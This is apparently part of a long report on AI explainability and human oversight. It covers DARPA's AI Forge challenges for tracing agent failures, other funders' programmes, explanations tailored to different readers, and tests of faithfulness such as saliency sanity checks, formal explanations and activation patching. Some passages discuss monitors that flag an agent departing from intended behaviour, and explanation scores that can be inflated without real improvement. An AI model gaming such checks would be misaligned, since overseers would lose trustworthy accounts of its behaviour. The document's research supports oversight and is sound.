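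An investigator could restore the agent to its state before the email, delete the email, and run it again. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so she would need to run it many times both with and without the email. If the agent approved the loan in 18 of 20 runs with the email and 2 of 20 without it, she would have good evidence that the email caused the failure.

She first has to suspect the email, though. Testing 400 steps one at a time, with 20 runs each, would take 8,000 runs. Restarting the agent from its state after step 200 would be quicker. If it still approves the loan in nearly every run, the cause lies earlier, and she can try step 100 next. Halving the range each time takes about nine rounds, or 180 runs. But this works only if one step sharply raises the chance of failure. DARPA also wants to explain failures that come from gradual drift, which may have no such step. Some events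 are also hard to rerun, such as a customer's replies to the agent.

DARPA therefore asks for tools that continuously monitor a system and keep verifiable records of its interactions, so that operators can analyse errors and assign accountability. The reruns can show that the email caused the loan, but not whether to blame the sender, the vendor or the bank employee who let the agent act on unchecked email.

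In a related challenge, the team can examine the agent's internals, and DARPA wants explanation tools that cover its whole sequence of actions, including how it formed goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory. When a monitor detects that the agent has departed from its intended behaviour, the explanation tools should generate testable hypotheses about why. For example, the agent might have approved the loan because its notes listed the company as sold, which an operator could test by correcting the notes.

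DARPA also suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints", patterns that identify a common type of failure or link odd behaviour to a particular training process. The emphasis on hypotheses is sensible because a complete log explains little. The bank's log would have 400 entries, with nothing to mark the email as more important than the rest.

### Automated explanations and their verification

Experts can't analyse every model by hand, so DARPA wants systems that automatically turn raw model behaviour into explanations for people in different roles, across text, images, audio and other sensor data. It warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. It therefore wants the explanations verified continuously, a clearer demand for faithfulness than it made in XAI or CLARA.

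DARPA leaves the method of verification to the applicants. One option is to derive a prediction from each explanation and test it. For example, if the explanation for a refusal is that the loan would exceed the legal limit, software could resubmit the file with a smaller loan within that limit. If the network still refused, the software would withhold the explanation.

Such a check would miss some errors. If a bank produced 10,000 explanations a month, 5% of them were wrong, and the check caught 80% of the wrong ones, the officers would still receive 100 wrong explanations a month. The officers might also trust these explanations more because the software had checked them.

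Tailoring explanations also adds work. A short version for a busy operator may leave out a condition that the engineer's version includes, so the system would have to verify each version separately.

### Science that experts can't judge

The last interpretability challenge of the first cycle is about AI systems that do computational research and may come to know more than the experts reviewing them. DARPA wants to evaluate both outputs that can be checked, such as code, proofs and experiments, and explanations, causal accounts and research judgements, for which the evidence may be contested or arrive late.

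Here DARPA would accept "traceable evidence packages", which identify errors in the AI's work and combine uncertain judgements from people and other AI systems into an assessment. It also wants ways to test whether the evaluators, including automated ones, are reliable.

A team could plant errors in scientific reports and count how many an automated judge finds. But human experts can recognise any error they plant themselves, so a judge that found 45 out of 50 might still miss the kind that only a more capable scientist would notice. The team could also record the judge's verdicts and compare them with later experiments that settle the question, but that could easily take longer than an AI Forge project lasts.

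### Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?

DARPA sets no numerical thresholds for any of these challenges. Universities propose their own approaches, and the AI Forge Governing Council decides which to fund. The council also watches the final demonstrations, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. Marge shows DARPA as the programme's lead and NSF as co-lead, with frontier AI companies on a scientific advisory board and a separate board for national security.

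Marge's chart includes infrastructure for testing and evaluation, but neither he nor GovSignals mentions an independent evaluator like the one in XAI or CLARA. If the council relies on demonstrations, it will be judging projects it chose, possibly on examples the teams chose. A tool is more impressive if it finds a fault that someone else planted than if it finds the cause of a failure its developers selected.

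The awards are also short. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of up to a year, whereas XAI ran for about four years. It puts the cost of these projects at $750,000 to $3m or more. GovSignals reports a first-cycle cap of $1.5m, which includes labour and overhead but not cloud computing. A team that has to develop and demonstrate a method within 12 months has little time to recruit operators and get ethics approval, so it will be tempted to rely on an automated benchmark.

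Access to models may be another constraint. The AI companies contribute credits for their frontier models, but credits for a commercial model normally give access to its outputs, not its internals. Outputs are enough for tracing failures from the outside, but a team working on internal causes would probably need a model whose weights are public, and might then have to show that its findings also apply to the models the military uses.

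AI Forge is a $40m programme, according to a Department of War release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If all of that went to awards at the first-cycle cap, it would pay for 26 projects across all the research areas. In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, and its *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first cycle as closed. DARPA does not appear to have named any funded projects since.

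### What changed in the second cycle

DARPA planned to update the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the second set, which has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds AI assurance as a fourth research area. The page also uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI, which probably explains the new name.

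Interpretability now has two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Both fall under the question of whether people can detect failures early enough to act, and determine what caused them and how to correct them. Correction was "extra credit" in XAI, so including it in the main question is a gain for overseers. The headings don't include tailoring explanations to different readers, though the detailed challenges may cover it.

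Early detection is easier to score than understanding. An evaluator can count the failures a tool predicted and the false alarms it raised, and measure how far ahead its predictions came. But when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 missions will fail, and a tool gives a warning for 9 of those and for 5% of the rest. It will raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its warnings will be real. An operator therefore still needs an explanation of what triggered a warning before she can decide whether to abandon the mission.

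The problem of checking science that is beyond human expertise now falls under AI assurance, which also covers how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. "Assurance" is therefore broader here than in CLARA.

### Funders outside DARPA

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called HIATUS in 2022. Its systems identify the author of a text from the writing style, or rewrite a text to hide who wrote it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said in its announcement of the programme that novice users should be able to understand, trust and verify the reasons for an attribution.

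An explanation for an authorship attribution might cite the author's habit of using semicolons before "but". It would be easy to read, but the model might have relied on something else, and a wrong attribution could put an innocent person under investigation. HIATUS includes rewriting systems that could provide a good test of the explanation. If one removes the semicolons and the model still attributes the text to the same author with the same confidence, the attribution did not depend on them.

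The European Commission takes a more general approach in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Under its 2024 call on explainable and robust AI, trustworthy systems should give "adequate, meaningful and complete" explanations when relevant, or insights into causality. These requirements can conflict, because a complete account of a large network would not be meaningful to most readers. Projects are left to resolve this conflict and propose their own indicators of progress, which experts then review. A hospital project and a factory project can therefore use different tests, but their results are hard to compare.

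The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) proposed something closer to CLARA in its 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI. People would write a specification of what is safe and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. An AI system would then supply a proof that its output meets the specification, and software would check the proof. Somebody would have to understand the specification and the world model, but nobody would have to read the proof. For a power grid, engineers would check whether the model describes the grid correctly and whether the specification rules out every kind of blackout that matters. This seems a better use of their time than reading thousands of lines of proof, although a mistake in the world model could make a valid proof worthless.

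China's National Natural Science Foundation (NSFC) has a major research plan on explainable and generalisable AI. It mainly covers theory, such as why deep learning works and how well it generalises to new data, and methods that combine rules with learning. The explanations it seeks are in effect meant for other researchers. A theorem about a class of networks could be a great scientific advance without helping a bank officer assess a particular loan.

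The US defence department is paying for similar work on rules and learning through SOLIR, a five-year, $7.5m university project. Ventsias (2026) reports in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* that the researchers will test their software on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response. One of them, Soheil Feizi, hopes the work will help AI explain how it reaches its conclusions.

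Germany's main research funder, the DFG, supports a centre at Paderborn and Bielefeld called Constructing Explainability, whose researchers treat explanation as something two parties build together in conversation. A system should therefore detect what a person has misunderstood and adjust its explanation. The officer could ask why an exemption doesn't apply and get an answer to that question instead of the whole proof. Such explanations are harder to standardise, because two officers with the same loan might have different conversations. The DFG also differs from DARPA in letting universities propose the research goals.

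A smaller American project measures explanations by how well they rebuild trust. The TRAILS institute, which NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology fund, is paying for a study of how the public reacts to AI failures. According to Ventsias (2026), in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*, the researchers will look at whether explanations tailored to people's worldviews rebuild trust better than technical detail alone. The result could help an agency that has fixed a faulty system and wants people to use it again. But restoring trust in a system that is still unreliable makes matters worse, so the study would be a better test of explanations if it also varied whether the system was reliable.

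The table compares these programmes with XAI and CLARA. Where a funder has no test for the explanation itself, the table lists the closest test that funder has described.

| Programme | Intended reader | Form of explanation | Test applied | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Analysts and operators | Reasons for outputs, shown in an interface | Users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust | Government evaluator |
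| CLARA | Subject-matter experts | Hierarchical proof in natural-deduction style | Form of the proof; accuracy of the system | IV&V team |
| AI Forge, cycle 1 | Operators and other roles | Causal claims, failure records, traces of actions | Testable predictions and mission benchmarks, without set thresholds | Governing Council, at demonstrations |
| AI Forge, cycle 2 | Not named in the headings | Early warnings, causes and corrections | Not given in the headings | Governing Council, at demonstrations |
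| HIATUS | Novice users | Features of writing style | Success at attributing and disguising texts | Separate test teams |
| Horizon Europe, 2024 call | Depends on the project | "Adequate, meaningful and complete" explanations | Indicators that each project proposes | Expert reviewers |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | People who write and check specifications | Specification, world model and proof | Validity of the proof | Proof-checking software |
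| NSFC plan | Researchers | Theory, and models that combine rules with learning | Scientific merit | Peer reviewers |
| DFG centre | People in conversation with a system | Dialogue that adapts to the person | Studies of how people come to understand | The centre's researchers |
| TRAILS study | The public | Explanations tailored to worldviews | Recovery of trust after a failure | The study's researchers |

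## How does an explanation for an expert differ from one for an operator?

DARPA's programmes are meant to produce explanations for different readers. Grosof wants CLARA's explanations to suit people who are "ideally" subject-matter experts. For CODORD, DARPA asked for proofs that people without training in logic could follow, and for AI Forge it names operators and "distinct user roles". A bank clerk who has never read Regulation W would count as a reader for CODORD and AI Forge, but not as one of CLARA's experts.

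### Three kinds of expertise

An expert can be someone who knows logic or machine learning, the field of application, or the system itself. A developer has the technical knowledge, and a compliance officer knows banking law. A clerk who has used the system every day for two years knows how it behaves, such as which scans it misreads and how far the loan records lag behind.

An officer who reads "no exemption applies" in the loan proof knows which exemptions the law allows, but may not know that the system writes this line whenever it finds no record of one. The developer knows that, but may never have heard of the exemption for government securities. The clerk may know neither, but she has seen several refusals reversed after the paperwork arrived late.

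*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises earlier frameworks for treating expertise and need as the same thing. These frameworks tend to give detailed debugging tools to developers because developers know machine learning, but an auditor might want the same detail without that training. The paper also criticises them for treating roles as fairly static. The clerk, for example, may train new staff next year and then need to know much more about how the system fails.

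### Who asks what

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposed six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence paid for the work. The questions below paraphrase the paper's goals for each role, applied to the loan.

| Role | In the loan case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developer | Why did the system get this wrong, and how do I fix it? |
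| Operator | Clerk | Did I enter the right information, and what should I pass on? |
| Executor | Compliance officer | Should the bank make this loan? |
| Decision-subject | The affiliate that wants the loan | Why did the bank refuse, and what would change its mind? |
| Data-subject | People named in the filings that trained the network | What is the system doing with my data? |
| Examiner | Investigator | What did the system do at the time, and why? |

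It isn't always obvious who has which role. In the paper's loan example, the employee who deals with the customer is only an operator, because senior staff have already decided what to do with each output. In its medical example, Tomsett and his co-authors disagreed about whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision. This matters for oversight because a bank could give its best explanation to an employee who has no power to act on it.

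People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. A lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system will game it. If the affiliate learns that it could still borrow $10m, it might take that and get an outsider to borrow the other $5m on its behalf. Regulation W's attribution rule is meant to cover this kind of arrangement.

Other lists divide people differently. IEEE P7001, a standards project on transparency in autonomous systems, has five groups, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), with separate groups for safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) identifies three roles in industry: builders, consumers and "breakers", who check whether a model behaves as it should. An overseer is often a breaker, and may know the field well but not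 know much about machine learning.

Most lists of the explanations each role needs come from reasoning about what people ought to need. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, instead asked 18 professionals who had developed or used AI systems, including military ones, what they wanted explained. All but two had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Participants also asked about the data more often than about the model's inner workings.

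These findings count against giving each job title its own explanation. But the participants described what they wanted, and nobody tested whether it would have helped them. They all had postgraduate degrees, and by the time of the interviews, the four who called themselves end users mainly did other work. The interviews are therefore better evidence about developers and managers than about clerks.

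Hoffman and his co-authors (2023) used the same interviews to write a "playbook" that lists what people in each role want explained and whom they need to reach. Trainers want a large collection of edge cases. Evaluators want to call the developers when the system does something bizarre. End users want to "poke around" in the system and talk to engineers they trust. A bank might therefore help its officer more by giving her the developer's phone number than by adding ten lines to the proof.

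### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the reader part of its definition of a good explanation. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand the explanation.
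- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on what the reader knows and what she needs it for, and this can change as she gains experience. A paragraph on how the bank adds up its loans might help a new clerk but waste her time a year later.

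Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, but NIST lets it vary with the level of detail. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who explains a finding fully to a colleague and more simply to a student. They accept that the simpler version may leave out details needed for a complete description of the system, but don't say how much it can leave out before it becomes inaccurate.

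None of the four principles requires the reasons to be sufficient for the conclusion, so an explanation that cited only the $40m already lent could arguably satisfy them all. The principle on knowledge limits resembles ANSR's regions of no-assurance but goes further, because it requires that the system should decline to answer when it gets a kind of filing it wasn't designed for.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the nearest thing to a successor. It recommends tailoring descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill level. The framework is voluntary and, like the principles, sets no minimum standard for an explanation.

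### One loan, four readers

Suppose a network uses the ownership filing to estimate a 0.90 probability that the borrower is an affiliate. As before, the new loan would take the total to $55m, above the $50m limit, and the system has found no exemption.

The **clerk** has a minute to release the loan or hold it. Her version could read:

> Hold this loan. It would bring this affiliate's total to $55m, above the $50m limit. If the borrower made a repayment today or says it is not an affiliate, send the file to compliance.

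This explanation leaves out the regulation, the exemptions and the 0.90. It lets her stop the loan and recognise two situations in which the system may be wrong. It doesn't equip her to overrule the system, but she shouldn't have to do that.

The **compliance officer** needs the proof, preferably with its premises at the top. It should include the source and date of the $40m balance, the page of the filing that names the owner, the network's probability of 0.90, and each exemption that the system considered and rejected. It can omit how the network computes its probabilities. She can then ask for missing documents, correct the balance or approve the loan under an exemption.

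The **developer** has to find out whether the network makes the same mistake elsewhere, so one refusal is of limited use to her. She needs the exact input, the versions of the network and the rules, the words in the filing that affected the 0.90, and a batch of similar files with the correct answers. She usually doesn't need the purpose of the 10% limit unless she is changing the rule. With this information she can reproduce the fault, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

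The **investigator** arrives a year later, when the records have changed. Suppose the affiliate had repaid $10m on the morning of the refusal, but the bank didn't enter the repayment until that afternoon. If she reran the system on the corrected records for that day, the total would be $45m and the system would approve the loan. She could easily conclude that the clerk had ignored an approval. Her explanation must include the balance the system had at the time, the text the clerk saw, and what the clerk did next. It should leave out anything the bank learned later, or clearly mark it as later information.

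Tomsett and colleagues similarly argue that if an examiner generates an explanation afterwards, it should be identical to the original, and any "what-if" tests should run on the system as it was when it made the decision. That could take a lot of storage for a model that keeps learning. A bank that updates a 10-gigabyte network once a week would store 52 copies a year, or 520 gigabytes. If the network changed after each of 120,000 decisions, full copies would take up 1.2 million gigabytes, so the bank would have to store only the changes or let the network learn less often.

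### When the same explanation helps only some readers

Research on teaching gives some of the clearest evidence that an explanation can help a beginner and hinder an expert. In 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reported experiments with trainees learning to read electrical circuit diagrams. Beginners did better when the diagrams had explanatory text built in, but more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone, apparently because reading text they didn't need took effort.

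In 1996, Danielle McNamara and colleagues found that readers who knew little about biology benefited from a biology text that spelled out every connection, while knowledgeable readers understood the material more deeply when the text left gaps for them to fill. This fits Hoffman's interviews, in which people said they wanted to work things out for themselves. But these studies measured learning, and an overseer may need to make a decision without learning anything lasting.

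In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues tested 302 people, mostly doctors, on diagnosing skin lesions. When an AI system showed them its probability for each possible diagnosis, their average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced gained the most. Showing the probabilities also helped more than showing similar images with known diagnoses. Faulty AI advice misled people at every level, including specialists. A list of probabilities gives more detail about the system's output but doesn't explain it, so the study is better evidence about who benefits from AI help than about who benefits from explanations.

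Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, sometimes with a mark on the image showing what the advice referred to. When the marked advice was labeled as coming from AI, it helped non-radiologists considerably and radiologists less. All the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show whether the mark helped non-radiologists see the problem for themselves or just made them more willing to agree, which would do harm when the advice was wrong.

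People aren't always good judges of which explanation suits them. Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert (2021) compared visual and written explanations of a model's predictions and found that lay users preferred the visual ones but did significantly worse with them. Combining the two formats improved their understanding.

Technical knowledge doesn't always protect a reader either. Upol Ehsan and colleagues showed people robots that explained their actions in different ways, including one that used only numbers. People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers too much. Those with the background tended to assume that a sound procedure had produced them, while the others took them as a sign of intelligence even if they couldn't interpret them. A developer could make the same mistake with the 0.90.

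These experiments support adapting explanations to what readers know, but not any particular design for a bank, because none of them tested a formal proof on a compliance officer and a clerk.

### A minute per file

The five main lines of the loan proof contain about 33 words, which most adults can read in under ten seconds. Checking them is harder, since looking up today's repayments in another system could take the rest of the clerk's minute. Her explanation therefore has to show which fact is most worth checking.

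Small additions to an explanation also add up when the workload is heavy. If the clerk handles 480 files in an eight-hour shift, at a minute each, ten extra seconds of reading per file would take her another 80 minutes a day. The bank might show explanations only for refusals, but if the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, the wrong explanations could all be among the approvals. A compliance officer could instead review 5% of all the files, which would be 24 a day, or two hours' work at five minutes each.

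Emergencies call for even shorter explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the words "tornado warning" are the whole explanation. The alert leaves out why the forecasters issued the warning, but a longer message might delay people who need to take shelter. Phillips and colleagues note that a little more information might help when people have stopped responding because of earlier false alarms.

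Time pressure may also change which kind of help works best. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance, and found that some forms became more useful relative to others when time was short. A person's tendency to over-rely on the AI was an important predictor of how they used the help. The bank should therefore test its explanations at the pace clerks work, since an explanation that works well in an unhurried lab study may work badly when clerks are busy.

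Some military systems act too fast for an operator to spend even ten seconds reading an explanation. DARPA describes the setting for AI Forge as one where systems act faster than traditional human oversight can follow. An operator who reads an explanation after the system has acted can't use it to prevent that action. She can still use explanations beforehand to decide what the system may do on its own, and later to decide whether to change those limits.

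### The case for and against tailoring

A single explanation won't suit everyone. The officer's version takes too long for the clerk to use, and the clerk's version contains too little information for the officer to approve an exemption. Five of the 18 people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed complained that explanations were either too shallow or too detailed, as one would expect if a single version had to serve everybody.

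The main objection to a simplified version is that it can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The clerk reads that the loan would exceed the limit and tells the customer that the law forbids it. The officer reads that the system has found no exemption and tells the same customer that pledging government securities might solve the problem. In a dispute, the bank might also be tempted to produce whichever version makes it look better.

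Leaving out the 0.90 could be worse. If the system treats every borrower above 0.50 as an affiliate, the clerk gets the same message at 0.52 as at 0.99. One way to judge a simplification is to ask whether the reader would act differently with the full version. The clerk would hold the loan at 0.99 either way, but at 0.52 she would probably want someone to read the filing. Her message should therefore tell her to send the file to compliance, which it can do without showing a probability.

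It is also hard to know which version of an explanation a person needs. Job titles are a poor guide if most people have several roles, and a new compliance officer may need more help than an experienced clerk. Letting readers choose to see more detail is safer than fixing the level in advance, although a busy reader may never look at it.

### One record for every version

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) proposes a way to keep the versions consistent. The system would produce a single "explanation object" containing everything that all the readers need, and each reader would get the parts that suit her. The object has three layers:

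- Traceability connects the explanation to the internal states of the model.
- Justification links features of the input to the output in terms people can understand.
- Assurance, in a different sense from CLARA's, refers to the policies that the system is supposed to follow.

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) combines traceability, justification and assurance layers with Tomsett's six roles. Its example is a system that identifies wildlife. For a picture of a gorilla, the traceability layer shows which parts of the image affected the answer, and the justification layer labels those parts as features of a gorilla. The assurance layer gives examples to show that the system doesn't mistake images of people for gorillas.

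For the loan, traceability would cover how the network arrived at 0.90 from the filing. Justification would contain the proof, and assurance would link it to Regulation W and the bank's policies. Software could then build the clerk's message from the proof and attach each sentence to the lines it came from. If the balance changed, every version of the explanation would change. The bank could test the versions by altering one fact, such as the collateral, and checking that they all still led to the same decision.

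This should prevent direct contradictions, but it makes every version depend on the same record. Suppose the clerk and the officer each miss 10% of wrong balances. If they check separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 1%. If they both rely on the $40m in the shared record and that figure is wrong, neither will catch the error, and their agreement may reassure the investigator. At least one of them should check the balance against something outside the record.

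Software also can't easily judge what to emphasize. It can confirm that each sentence in the clerk's message comes from the proof, but a person has to decide that a possible repayment belongs in the message and an unlikely exemption doesn't, and test that decision with clerks.

Some readers won't be allowed to see the whole record. Tomsett and colleagues suggest limiting access by role to protect personal data and intellectual property, and Phillips and colleagues warn that someone could combine several harmless explanations to work out how a system operates. A borrower who gets only a short version has to trust that the bank has made it consistent with the full record. An independent examiner with full access could check a sample of the short versions against the record.

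The traceability layer is the hardest to supply. A rule-based system can save its derivation as it runs, but a neural network produces a long list of numbers, which another method has to translate into a statement such as "the network relied on the parent company's name". If that method is wrong, all four readers can receive explanations that agree with each other but misdescribe what the network did.

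## Can an explanation be checked against what the model computed?

The bank can test a claim such as "the network relied on the parent company's name" in several ways. Most involve changing something in the filing or inside the network and checking whether the result fits the explanation. The tests support different claims, so an explanation method can pass one and fail another.

### Removing the inputs that matter

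Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For the ownership filing, the parent company's name might get the highest score. The simplest test is to delete the name and run the network again. If the network's estimated probability that the borrower is an affiliate falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the name mattered. Researchers call this a test of comprehensiveness. In a test of sufficiency, they keep only the high-scoring parts and check whether the output stays about the same.

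Deleting one input at a time can miss a cause. If the letterhead also identifies the parent company, the network's output may stay at 0.90 when the tester deletes only the name or only the letterhead, and change only when she deletes both. If she never tried deleting both, she would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

A deletion can also create a document unlike any the network has seen. If a filing has a blank where the owner's name should be, the probability may fall because the blank is unusual. To address this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the network for inputs altered in that way. Few networks in use would meet the second condition. A tester who can't retrain the network could replace the owner's name with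 that of an unrelated company, so that the filing at least looks normal.

These scores would also make poor contract targets, because a team could raise them without improving anything an overseer sees. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), earlier research found ways to inflate both sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

### Scrambling the network

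In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing which inputs matter. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. If it stayed the same, it couldn't have depended on anything the network had learned.

A common method explains a model's output by how sensitive it is to each input. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, these sensitivities are the two weights. If the weights are 3 and 1, the explanation is (3, 1), and if the tester scrambles them to −2 and 5, the explanation becomes (−2, 5), so the method passes the test.

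Some popular methods for producing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove the decision, failed this kind of check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo's team found two such methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, to be independent of both the model's weights and its training data. Their maps can still look convincing, because a program that only traces the outlines in a photograph of a bird will highlight the bird regardless of what the network computed.

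Passing the test proves fairly little, since a method that gave every score the wrong sign would still produce different scores when the weights changed. Failing it isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images and the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed once the researchers designed a more suitable task.

### Planting the answer

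The difficulty with all these tests is that nobody knows the correct explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* avoided this problem by building images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so they knew which object each map should highlight. The methods they tested mostly highlighted the correct object.

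The bank could do something similar by training a copy of its network on files in which only the borrower's line of business determines the decision. If the explanation method then lists the loan's size as a reason, the bank should stop using that method.

But a method that finds a planted cause may not find a natural one. A planted cause is usually simple and strong, whereas the bank's real network may combine hundreds of weak clues. The tester also knows only which input determined the training labels, and this tells her little about how the network used it.

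### Explanations with a guarantee

Automated reasoning can replace some of this sampling with proof. A formal abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the same output whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal, meaning that removing any value from it would break the guarantee.

Suppose a network decides whether a loan over the limit qualifies for an exemption, using three yes-or-no inputs:

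- x₁: the collateral agreement is signed
- x₂: cash covers the loan
- x₃: government securities cover the loan

It computes f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). For a loan with all three, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1, so the loan qualifies. To find the explanations, hold some of the values at 1 and let the others vary:

| Values held at 1 | Can the output change? |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | No, since 1 AND (1 OR x₃) is always 1 |
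| x₁ and x₃ | No, since 1 AND (x₂ OR 1) is always 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | Yes, if x₁ = 0 |
| x₁ only | Yes, if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 |
| x₂ only, or x₃ only | Yes, if x₁ = 0 |

There are therefore two explanations the officer could read: the loan qualifies because the agreement is signed and cash covers the loan ({x₁, x₂}), or because the agreement is signed and securities cover the loan ({x₁, x₃}). Both are correct, but an officer who sees only the first may think the loan would stop qualifying if the borrower withdrew the cash.

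Suppose another network computes (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃). It gives the same output as the first network for all eight possible inputs, so it has the same two explanations, but it computes that output differently. The first network checks whether the loan has any acceptable backing and then checks the signature, while the second checks the signature twice, once with the cash and once with the securities.

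The difference appears only when someone changes an intermediate step. Forcing "x₂ OR x₃" to 0 in the first network makes it reject the exemption. Forcing "x₁ AND x₂" to 0 in the second changes nothing, because the securities still qualify the loan. A formal explanation is true of the function a network computes but doesn't describe how the network computes it. That is enough for an officer who wants to know which documents the decision depends on, but a developer who wants to remove the cash exemption needs to know which network she is editing.

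### How far the guarantees scale

The loan example has only eight inputs, but an image has so many that software has to analyze whole ranges of pixel values at once. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues made this faster in *FAME* (2026). The usual approach is to release one pixel at a time and use a verifier, a program that tries to prove the output can't change, to check that the guarantee still holds. Pixels that are safe to release individually may not be safe to release together. In the loan example, either x₂ or x₃ can be released, but releasing both breaks the guarantee. FAME calculates a limit on the combined effect of a batch of pixels and releases the whole batch if that limit is low enough.

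Boumazouza and colleagues compared the existing method, VERIX+, with a version sped up with FAME, using small networks that classify images of handwritten digits or traffic signs. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to find one.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | With FAME |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
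| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The explanations got smaller on three of the four networks and slightly larger on the other. They are still large. An explanation of 224 pixels covers 29% of a 784-pixel digit image, and a person would struggle to see a reason in that.

The guarantee is also narrower than in the loan example. It covers only small changes to the remaining pixels, at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so a larger change could still alter the answer. The team also produced what it believes are the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, though on a standard set of small photographs.

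Formal explanations of language models are much further off. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) covers only a simple type of network and states that its method would probably need substantial adaptation for text, because words don't vary smoothly as pixel brightness does. A bank could realistically hope for formal explanations of a small network that takes 20 figures from a loan record as input, but not of the language model that processes its contracts.

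### Changing activity inside the network

Researchers study the mechanism by changing activations, the numbers that a network's components compute as it processes an input. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, such as a filing that names a parent company and an otherwise identical filing that names an unrelated one. They copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If copying one component's activations changes the answer, that component carries information that matters to the decision.

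Researchers use this method to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes a typical score. The tester runs the network on the original input but overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from the altered input. The circuit scores 1 if the output stays exactly the same, and 0 if it does no better than a network with every connection cut.

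The direction of copying affects what the tester finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two cases, which the exemption rule can illustrate. To qualify, a loan needs a signature and some form of backing, such as cash or securities. The signature and the backing form an AND. Breaking either one changes the answer, so a tester who copies altered activations into a normal run will find both. Cash and securities form an OR, so breaking one changes nothing while the other still works. To find both, the tester has to start from a run in which neither works and restore them one at a time.

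Language models have this kind of redundancy too. When a researcher switches off an important attention head, a component that moves information between words, backup heads may contribute more. She could then underestimate how much the first head normally contributes.

Some of the circuits are small. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers, across 25 combinations of model and task. The researchers started from a fully altered run and restored the most important connections first. In 21 of the 25, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in the grade. On one task, restoring five was enough for a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

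That is strong evidence that those connections are enough to produce the grade, but it doesn't show that only they could. The figures are medians, so the circuit may do worse on many individual answers, which are what an overseer usually has to deal with. The circuits held up well when the researchers reworded the instructions, but changed noticeably when they renamed the field labels in the prompt.

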